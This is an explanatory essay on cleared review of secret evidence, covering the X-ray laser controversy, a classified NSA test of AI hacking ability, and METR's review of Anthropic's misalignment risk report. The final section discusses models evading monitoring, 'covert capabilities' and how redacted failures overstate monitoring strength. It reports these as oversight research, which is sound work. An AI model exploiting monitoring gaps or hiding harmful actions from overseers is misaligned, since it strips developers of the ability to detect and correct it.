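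Vishwarupe and colleagues say their rules would reduce the need for later refutations, because reviewers would examine the evidence before publication. Some errors would still get through, and to refute a controlled claim, a critic would need the evidence the panel saw. The public summary in the Frontier-7B example includes a promise of access for qualified researchers, but only a placeholder for the procedure.

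## The X-ray laser: what cleared physicists could and could not correct

The confidential panel proposed for NeurIPS would be new to machine learning, but the US government has shown secret weapons research to scientists with security clearances for decades. In the 1980s, several groups of these scientists examined claims that a nuclear bomb could power a laser able to destroy Soviet missiles, and they found errors in the measurements. By then the boldest claims had reached senior officials, some of whom never received a correction, and the public first heard of the errors from a newspaper.

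### A laser powered by a bomb

The project, called Excalibur, belonged to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. A nuclear explosion gives off an intense burst of X-rays. Livermore proposed surrounding a bomb in space with thin rods that would absorb some of this energy and release it as narrow X-ray beams just before the blast destroyed the rods. Each beam could in theory hit a different missile thousands of kilometres away. The laboratory tested the laser underground in Nevada in November 1980 and concluded that it worked. Nobody outside the weapons laboratories could repeat the experiment, which required another nuclear explosion. The public learned of the test through a leak in February 1981, when the trade magazine *Aviation Week* described it and suggested that one space shuttle could carry enough of these lasers to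 stop a Soviet attack.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, and the X-ray laser became part of the research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, and his colleague Lowell Wood promoted the laser to senior officials. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, thought they exaggerated. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, sets out the statements he objected to. These are the main ones:

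| Claim | Woodruff's view | Did the official hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 1983, Teller to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser: test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and the laser was ready for engineering | The agreement was only "qualitative", and the laser was not ready | In a memo and a brief meeting, within two months |
| December 1984, Teller to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator: one laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | In a two-hour briefing, with nothing left in writing |
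| December 1984, Teller to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser: with luck, this advanced laser might be possible in principle within a few years | Overly optimistic | No |
| April 1985, Wood to William Casey, director of the CIA: tests had reached certain levels of energy and efficiency | They had not | No |

The desk-sized weapon was a newer design called Super-Excalibur. In December 1984 it was mainly a theory, and Livermore had not tried it in a nuclear test. In February 1986 the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, told a House committee that no data supported the claim about the Soviet missile force.

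Woodruff had drafted letters to correct what Teller had told Keyworth and Nitze, but Batzel preferred that he not send them, and he didn't. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not misread him. That is a reasonable answer for Keyworth, but Nitze had no training in physics. In the letter to Nitze, Batzel objected mainly to Woodruff's comments on funding, which he thought should go through the Department of Energy. Woodruff could have cut those comments and kept the technical corrections.

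Woodruff was not always more cautious than Teller. Sixteen days after drafting the letter to Keyworth, he sent officials a memo saying that two of the three measured quantities were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. GAO found that Livermore's scientists had no agreed figure for how close a result must be to a prediction to count as quantitative agreement, so neither man could show that the other had used the word "quantitative" wrongly.

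### Errors in the measurements

To judge the laser as a weapon, scientists had to know its total power, its colour, how far the beam spread, when it turned on and how long it lasted. One instrument measured both power and timing. According to the Department of Energy's answers in GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), the pulse was so intense that it interacted strongly with the measuring device, so scientists were unsure whether their power measurement was right.

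Livermore's own scientists raised this problem when they analysed the test data. The laboratory had presented results to the SDI's managers in June 1985 and had to brief them again in July with revised figures. Wood had used the uncorrected figures when he briefed Casey in April. Most of the scientists GAO later questioned said Wood's statement about the laser's energy was technically correct on those figures, so he seems to have repeated the laboratory's error rather than made his own. But Casey had heard a figure that Livermore's scientists no longer believed, and Woodruff could not arrange a meeting with him.

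The public first learned of this on 12 November 1985, when the *Los Angeles Times* reported that scientists at Livermore, at the rival weapons laboratory Los Alamos and in the advisory group JASON had found serious technical problems. The newspaper dated the first critique to August 1984. Two members of Congress asked GAO to investigate.

In its public answer of June 1986, GAO confirmed that past calculations of the laser's power had been inaccurate, but did not give the size or direction of the error. It said the instruments had no "design flaw" but that it could not explain why in an unclassified document. It also saw no need to have delayed the latest nuclear test until the instruments were better, and kept its reasons secret. Readers therefore could not tell whether the error mattered for a weapon.

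GAO interviewed everyone the newspaper had named as a critic or reviewer. All of them accepted that the device had produced laser light, and they generally supported the programme. GAO noted that they were participants or peer reviewers, not independent critics. That makes their support weaker evidence, but they had still caught the error, and anyone outside the programme would have lacked the data to do so.

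### What the 1988 review compared

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore, alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him. The dispute became public that year, and Representative George Brown asked GAO to look into what officials had been told.

GAO compared Teller's and Wood's statements with those of Livermore's management and X-ray laser staff, and found that most of the two men's statements had official counterparts. For example, a few weeks before Wood briefed Casey, Woodruff's deputy had given the Department of Energy a similar figure for the number of beams that one laser could aim. The comparison shows whether Teller and Wood departed from the laboratory's official position, but not whether that position was true, because GAO accepted management's information without verifying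 it and did not judge who was right. GAO would therefore have found nothing wrong if everyone at Livermore had been too optimistic.

GAO's comparison also left out the boldest claim, that a desk-sized laser could stop the whole Soviet land-based force. GAO did not search Livermore's records for anything similar because, it said, the claim described a possible use of a theoretical concept. It did not examine Woodruff's grievance either. It asked selected Livermore scientists whether Teller and Wood had been accurate, and reported that the scientists disagreed with one another, but not how many took each side.

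The Department of Energy had already commissioned two inquiries, one from a former president of the Sandia weapons laboratory and one from John Foster, who had directed Livermore in the 1960s. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. Foster added that the officials who received the claims did not feel misled. McFarlane, one of those officials, had never heard Woodruff's objections, so his not feeling misled is weak evidence that he wasn't.

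Brown received a classified briefing in February 1988, and GAO released a public version in July. It quoted Teller's letters at length but replaced the dates and technical figures with phrases in brackets, such as "[in the foreseeable future]". Readers could see that Teller was more hopeful than Woodruff, but not by how many years. Representative Pete Stark called the report inaccurate, misleading and biased, and asked GAO to retract it. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

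Congress cut the project's budget sharply in 1988, and the project ended in 1992 without producing a weapon. This outcome fits Woodruff's forecast better than Teller's, but because of the cuts, nobody found out what more money could have achieved.

### The physicists' public report

While Livermore's critics argued in secret, the American Physical Society (APS), a professional association of physicists, was trying to produce a public technical assessment. Its council authorised a study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) in November 1983, eight months after Reagan's speech. A senior Pentagon official endorsed the idea, but the society set up the study group itself and sought grants from two private foundations.

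The co-chairs were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on laser spectroscopy, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Of the 15 members, eight came from universities and four worked for Sandia, the Air Force Weapons Laboratory or the US Military Academy. None listed Livermore as an employer. The members had access to classified information and received extensive help from government agencies, laboratories and contractors.

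Getting the report past the censors took more than six months, as Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* recounts:

- On 25 September 1986 the group submitted over 800 typed pages that it considered unclassified.
- In December the SDI's managers said that about half of it was classified. The two sides went through it paragraph by paragraph, and members replaced many of the disputed passages with their own calculations or with references to published work.
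- Officials and lawyers at the Pentagon, the armed services, the State Department and the Department of Energy then read it.
- On 21 March 1987 Patel received a version with deletions that the group found unacceptable, because it considered the missing parts crucial to the report's integrity. After negotiations, the government restored some of them.
- The society released the report on 23 April.

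Its main conclusion was that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The group said there was too little information to decide whether such weapons could work, and that finding out would take a decade or more of intensive research even in the best case.

*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, the executive summary by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, gives figures for most of the weapons that readers can check and dispute. Excimer lasers, which use short-lived gas molecules, had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules. The group calculated that a ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, 10,000 times as much.

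The summary has no such figures for the X-ray laser. Bloembergen and colleagues state, citing published articles, that a bomb-driven X-ray laser had worked but that nobody had proved it could be militarily useful. The society's grant proposal had excluded any evaluation of how a bomb powers the laser, as "an inherently classified subject". A subcommittee reviewed the laser's progress anyway. Readers gained the opinion of well-informed people with little conflict of interest, but they could not follow the reasoning behind it.

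*Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (1987), published by the pro-SDI Heritage Foundation and dated the day after the release, accused the group of drawing conclusions about the whole programme from a study of directed-energy weapons alone, and of not substantiating its estimate of how long the research would take. The first charge has some force, because while the study was under way the SDI's managers had shifted their short-term plans to kinetic weapons, which destroy missiles by hitting them. But Bloembergen and colleagues said plainly that they had not reviewed those weapons. The second charge is harder to dismiss, because a forecast of "a decade or more" rests on judgement even when the physics behind it is public.

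Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos wrote a 70-page critique. *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) contains a point-by-point argument between him and the co-chairs over ten technical issues. The SDI's directed-energy office circulated the report with its own comments and invited further debate, "both classified and unclassified". Teller's letters had received no such scrutiny, since few people knew what was in them.

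### JASON

The APS group broke up after its report, but JASON has advised the government since 1960. It is a standing group of scientists, most of them academics, who hold top-secret clearances and meet for several weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) put the membership at 30 to 40, half of them physicists.

JASON's management chooses new members, who can usually stay as long as they like. Government agencies pay for the studies and bring the questions, which JASON helps to define. The questions must be specific and answerable, and JASON gives technical answers without policy advice. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion. The Pentagon dropped an army rail gun, which fires projectiles by electric current, after JASON found that making it small enough for a tank would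 require too many wildly improbable advances. In 1995 JASON concluded that the US could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without testing them, which helped President Bill Clinton to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests.

Between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified in 2011, and most of those never reach the public. Some are unclassified from the start, such as a 2020 study for the Census Bureau on analysing business data securely. Others come out long afterwards, such as a 1967 report by JASON members against using nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, which a research institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act in 2002. JASON doesn't track what becomes of its advice, so outsiders can't calculate how often it has been right.

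### What made cleared review work or fail

Sponsors have tried to choose the reviewers. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which supplied nearly half of the group's budget, told JASON to accept three new members. JASON refused, saying the three did not meet its standards, and lost the contract. A panel that chooses its own members is harder for a sponsor to fill with allies, but it can still end up with people who think alike. JASON began as a group of atomic physicists, and in 2011 only a tenth of its members were women. The APS, a professional society, convened university scientists alongside military ones, which gave critics less reason to suspect a closed group.

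The questions reviewers are given matter as much as their independence. According to the Department of Energy, Livermore had requested most of the scientific reviews of the X-ray laser. A laboratory may request reviews because it honestly wants to find its mistakes, but reviewers who answer only its questions may never see a letter to the White House. The APS group had more freedom but still could not judge how well the government was running its research, because, as the head of its review committee, George Pake, wrote, the work was too secret and too broad. JASON can refuse a badly framed question, but it needs an agency to fund work on a better one.

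Reviewers also need the raw data. The scientists who found the measurement problem had the test results and knew how the instruments worked. GAO had security clearances and access to Livermore's files in 1988, but it took the official account as its standard, so it could only find inconsistencies with that account. Cleared reviewers of a secret AI test would have the same limitation if they saw the company's summary but not the transcripts.

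A public summary lets outsiders find faults in a panel's reasoning, as long as the sponsor does not control the wording. The APS group could reject the government's cuts because its report belonged to the society, and a public refusal to publish would have embarrassed the SDI. GAO was less able to bargain over secrets in its 1986 answers, and it printed conclusions without the reasons for them.

The Livermore affair also shows the harm in keeping dissent off the record. One of the Department of Energy's investigators thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete if more of Woodruff's views had been in writing. Afterwards Livermore planned a written policy to separate official opinions from personal ones. Under such a policy, Nitze would have learned that Teller was speaking for himself, but not that the man in charge of the programme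 disagreed. The bird flu board handled dissent better in 2012, when it made its split vote public.

Even a panel with all these advantages needs money and clearances from the government it advises. After the break with DARPA, a more senior Pentagon research office rescued JASON, and Finkbeiner wrote in 2011 that its position "now seems secure". In 2019 the same part of the Pentagon cancelled the contract without giving a reason. The agency that manages the nuclear stockpile stepped in, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep using the group, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020). The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON, so the House added $3 million.

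JASON now has about 70 members. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs its meetings and secure facilities, and was the only bidder for the contract in 2021, according to the procurement site HigherGov. In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to take over when that contract expired in August, and limited the search to university-affiliated and federally funded research centres because it wanted unbiased research. A separate HigherGov (2026) entry lists a $7 million order for MITRE's support that runs until the end of February 2027. It is unclear who will manage JASON after that.

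## The classified American test of AI hacking ability

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and put the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency, in charge of the results. The order does not provide for a group of outside scientists like JASON to check the test. But it lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials could probably arrange such a check without a new order.

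### What the order says

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days for two tasks. They had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's hacking ability and sets the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. For a company that takes part, the order implies roughly these steps:

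1. The company asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others.
3. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The company releases the model to "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government.
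5. The company releases the model more widely. The order sets no date or condition for this.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners. Breaking Defense (2026) described them as coming before publication, but the public could wait longer. A draft that leaked in May allowed up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

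The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Breaking Defense argued that companies nevertheless can't opt out of the NSA's oversight. The order's text partly supports this, because it doesn't require a company's consent for a designation. But the NSA can't test a model it can't run, so a company that declines to take part can at least delay the test until it releases the model.

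The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, provides no new money and leaves it unclear who should do technical work such as building the benchmark. The test also covers only hacking, so the ability to help people make biological weapons would not make a model covered. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no legal rights against the government. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore can't rely on the order to challenge the decision in court.

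### Civilian testing before the order

Until June, AI companies dealt mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department. It had completed more than 40 evaluations of unreleased models, some of which never came out, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026.

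CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had also formed the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024 to pool expertise across the government. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA, and from the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. So the NSA already had a part in testing, and the 2026 order gave its director the final say on hacking. Several agencies are less likely than one to overlook a problem, but TRAINS still didn't provide a check from outside the government.

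CAISI was never fully open either. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. But CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so outsiders could run their own tests and compare the results.

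In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The directive came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, understood the reports to mean that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible, arguing that open findings help later researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask for its benchmark to be made public.

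### The unpublished framework

The government finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August White House staff went through it with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that companies that weren't invited still didn't know what it contained. The order makes the benchmark classified, but it doesn't classify the framework or require anyone to publish it.

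That week the White House also told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). Other teams could have tested the same models, so excluding them removes the best opportunity for an outside check.

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not name any participating company, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating.

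The most specific information since then has come from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It wanted to know which companies were taking part and the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

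What it produced on 30 October was an index of 30 records, all of which it withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them:

| Record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July |
| Draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May |
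| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September |

The 28 messages are the closest thing to a published statistic about the programme. They suggest that officials were treating at least one model as covered, and approving who could use it, five weeks before they finished the framework. They don't show how many models the government reviewed, since all 28 could concern the same one.

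The first date fits OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting the model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts both events. But a request to limit a launch doesn't prove a designation, and the government did not specify in its letter which models the framework covers.

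Members of Congress have mostly asked questions so far. Several senators wrote to the administration in the summer to request information about the framework. By early December, no agency appeared to have published a designation, a count of reviews or a test result.

### What secrecy protects and what else it hides

The government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding the records because disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and said that the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists and that some records would reveal legal advice or internal deliberations.

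Some of this is persuasive. Attackers who knew which companies had early access to a powerful hacking model would know where to try to steal it. But the programme keeps several different things secret, and the case for secrecy is much better for some than for others:

| What the public can't see | Could publishing it do harm? |
|---|---|
| Test tasks and working attacks | Yes. Attackers could copy them, and developers could train models on them |
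| Threshold for a covered model | Possibly. A developer could tune a model to score just below it |
| Who runs the tests | Names might put staff at risk, but their qualifications and agencies would not |
| Number of models reviewed | Very unlikely. CAISI published its own count |
| Which models are covered | A little. It would tell thieves which models to target, though companies already advertise their models' hacking skill |
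| How a company can dispute a result | No |

The framework is hard to place in the top row. The order already describes the framework's purpose publicly, and officials went through the framework with staff from several competing companies. Parts of its seven pages may be sensitive, but it would be surprising if the government couldn't safely release a single sentence.

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects to giving an intelligence agency this role without saying who evaluates the models, on what terms, and who learns the conclusions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, goes further and calls the programme voluntary "in name only". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The think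 tank argues that OpenAI had this in mind when it agreed two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6. It also warns that an administration could secretly favour its friends in choosing trusted partners. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders can't rule it out while the names and criteria are secret.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that the United States needs the kind of licensing body the order was written to avoid, because the Anthropic episode showed the voluntary approach failing. A mandatory system would stop companies from avoiding the test, but it would also make a faulty test more damaging, since no company could ignore the result.

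The NSA has an interest in the outcome. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the agency is already using Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well the model can find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If the NSA designates a model as covered, the government asks its developer for early access under the framework. The NSA also sets the threshold for that designation, so it may gain from setting it low. But the administration wants American companies to release models quickly, which creates pressure to set it high. Outsiders can't tell whether either pressure has affected the threshold.

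### What a designation tells an outside scientist

If a designation did become public, it would be a claim that the capability is present, made by an agency with great expertise in hacking. That would be some evidence even without the details, but its strength would depend on how often the test raises false alarms.

Suppose half of all new leading models have the hacking ability that worries the NSA, and its test flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. A flagged model then has a 90% chance of having the ability. But if the test flags 60% of the others, because its threshold is low or its targets are easy, the chance falls to 60%, barely above the 50% chance before the test. The NSA has published nothing that would let anyone work out which case is closer to the truth.

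The lack of a designation is even harder to interpret. If every model takes the better test, a model without a designation has only a 10% chance of having the ability. If companies submit a random half of their models, that chance rises to 37%, because many undesignated models have never taken the test. The chance for designated models stays at 90%. Low participation therefore mainly weakens the conclusion that an undesignated model lacks the ability, and weakens it further if companies hold back the models they expect to fail. Excluding open-weight models has a similar effect, since they will have no designation however well they hack.

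A model may pass the test because the testers didn't try hard enough. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review period might be too short to identify the risks. A skilled team could do a lot in 30 days, but outsiders don't know how much of that time the NSA spends testing or what tools it uses.

The government's permission to release a model isn't an absence claim either. When officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, they may have decided that it was not very dangerous, that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, or that the trusted partners had had time to repair their systems. Each reason would imply something different about the model.

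The NSA could make its results more informative without revealing any tasks by running the benchmark on some older downloadable models and publishing only which of them exceeded the threshold. Other teams could then test the same models and compare their results with the NSA's. This would show roughly where the threshold lay, so the NSA might prefer to do it for a threshold it had already replaced.

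A hash commitment would help reduce suspicion of favouritism. Before each test, the NSA could add random characters to its written threshold, so that nobody could guess the text, and publish a hash of the result. If a company complained, the agency could show the full text to a judge or a congressional committee. A match with the published hash would prove that the agency had not changed the threshold after seeing whose model was involved, but not that the threshold was sensible.

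### Federally funded research centres as assessors

The most detailed proposal for outside checking comes from Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. Contractors run these centres, but they depend on federal support. Liu names four candidates with experience in AI and cybersecurity:

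- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and Defense Department contracts, which should keep the extra time and cost manageable. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services. Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, which wouldn't require giving anyone access to secret information.

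FedRAMP offers limited reassurance as a model for a classified test, because its security requirements are public. A cloud company that fails can read the rule and argue that the assessor misapplied it. An AI company could challenge a classified threshold this way only if officials showed it the relevant part.

The larger difficulty is that the centres may not be independent enough of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. This is meant to help the centre give objective advice, and it may often do so. But the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, directly sponsors one of Liu's four candidates, the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Engineers there would be judging a test that belongs to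 their main customer. They would have an interest in keeping the NSA's goodwill even if, as Liu says, they have no stake in whether a particular model is covered.

A centre with a different sponsor would reduce this problem. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded centre for the Commerce Department that would, among other things, develop ways to measure and evaluate AI models. The centre could examine the NSA's benchmark without depending on the NSA for its budget, though it would take time to build and would still answer to the same president. Letting CAISI work with the NSA, as Budd requested, would be quicker because CAISI already has testers and agreements with the companies.

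The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosures when the government restricts a model, and to give companies access to the courts. Secrecy need not prevent court review, because judges can read classified evidence in private. Judges are well placed to decide whether officials followed their own rules, but would need technical advisers to decide whether the benchmark measures hacking ability.

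### What a cleared panel would need

The X-ray laser affair suggests that reviewers, whoever they are, would need more than a summary from the NSA. They would need the tasks, the tools the model had, the complete transcripts, the threshold and a record of any changes to it. They should also be able to rerun some of the tests and try their own attacks on a model that the NSA had placed below the threshold.

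They wouldn't have to do this for every model. An assessor who examined each one would have to finish within the same 30 days as the NSA or delay the release. A panel could instead review the benchmark once or twice a year, using models already released. It would find mistakes too late to correct the first designations they affected, but in time to keep them from affecting later ones.

Publication needs settling in advance. Government censors held up the American Physical Society's report for more than six months, and in 2026 several new models can appear in that time. The NSA and the panel could agree beforehand on a short list of things the panel may always publish:

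- how many models the NSA tested and how many it designated
- how often the panel's scores disagreed with the NSA's
- whether the members thought the testers had tried hard enough
- how the members voted, with any dissent in the dissenters' own words

None of these would tell an attacker how to break into anything. Outsiders would still have to trust the panel, but they would learn whether its members agreed with the NSA and how much they had checked.

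Members would be harder to find than for a panel of physicists in the 1980s, because the government normally grants security clearances only to US citizens and many leading AI researchers in the country are not. The June directive against Anthropic applied a broad nationality rule, barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. As written, the directive would also have stopped British government testers from using the models. The administration has since lifted the restrictions, but in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

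Scientists also can't apply for a clearance by themselves. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them, which favours people at defence laboratories over university researchers. Many of the people who know best how to draw out a model's abilities work for AI companies, so they would be judging their employer's product or a competitor's. They could explain their methods to the panel without voting, as industry researchers would under the plan for NeurIPS.

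Some qualified people would refuse to join the panel. People with clearances must protect what they learn for life, and a researcher who studies AI hacking in public might have to submit later papers for government review. Others would not want to work with an intelligence agency. If most critics of the programme stayed away, the panel would be mostly people who already trusted the NSA. One remedy is to have a second group, without clearances and open to foreigners, review an unclassified description of the test's design. They couldn't check the results, but they could spot a missing control or an unjustified conclusion and pass their questions to the panel members who can see the data.

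## METR's review of an Anthropic risk report with access to withheld evidence

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, already does for Anthropic roughly what a cleared panel would do for the NSA. It reads evidence that the company keeps from the public, then publishes its own judgement. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it found the supporting evidence poor.

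### Who METR is and who pays for it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) split off from another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023. It has about 35 employees and measures what AI models can do on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free. Donors fund METR, which said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

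The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not really independent of Anthropic. Free tokens are worth a lot of money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the first risk report that METR reviewed. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

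These ties are a good reason to discount METR's agreement with Anthropic, but they can't explain why METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

### What METR could read and publish in October

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 risk report. The reviewers did not test the models or go through the records behind the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

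Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft but says it did not change any conclusion. The published review is critical, so Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to protect its image. But the public might never have heard of a harsher review if Anthropic had vetoed one.

### Agreement, mainly because the models were limited

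The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misalignment into eight claims. Six of them give three separate reasons to expect no catastrophe:

- The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- They are probably not severely misaligned, and the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
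- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

If any one of these held firmly enough, the risk would be low even if the other two failed. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

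This matters because a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities holds only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic already had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, by the time METR published its review. If the conclusion had depended on good monitoring instead, it might have carried over to that model.

METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much its agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that the risk is high at 20%, and METR would agree with Anthropic in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If METR would also wrongly agree in 10% of cases where the risk is high, its agreement should lower the reader's estimate to under 3%. If it would wrongly agree in 60% of those cases, the estimate should fall only to about 14%. METR has given no such figures, and it could hardly have worked them out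 from one document.

### How redaction made the monitoring look better

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the August report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This can happen without any false statement or intent to mislead. Examples of successful monitoring are usually safe to publish, while examples of failed monitoring may show attackers where the gaps are, so a company that removes only dangerous details will tend to remove more failures than successes. A redacted account of safeguards is therefore likely to look somewhat too good, even when readers trust the company completely. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, judged the public version favourably, presuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

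Anthropic also told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the factor might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is consistent with the public statement, but readers could not tell from the statement how close the number was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

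### More access for METR, less evidence for readers

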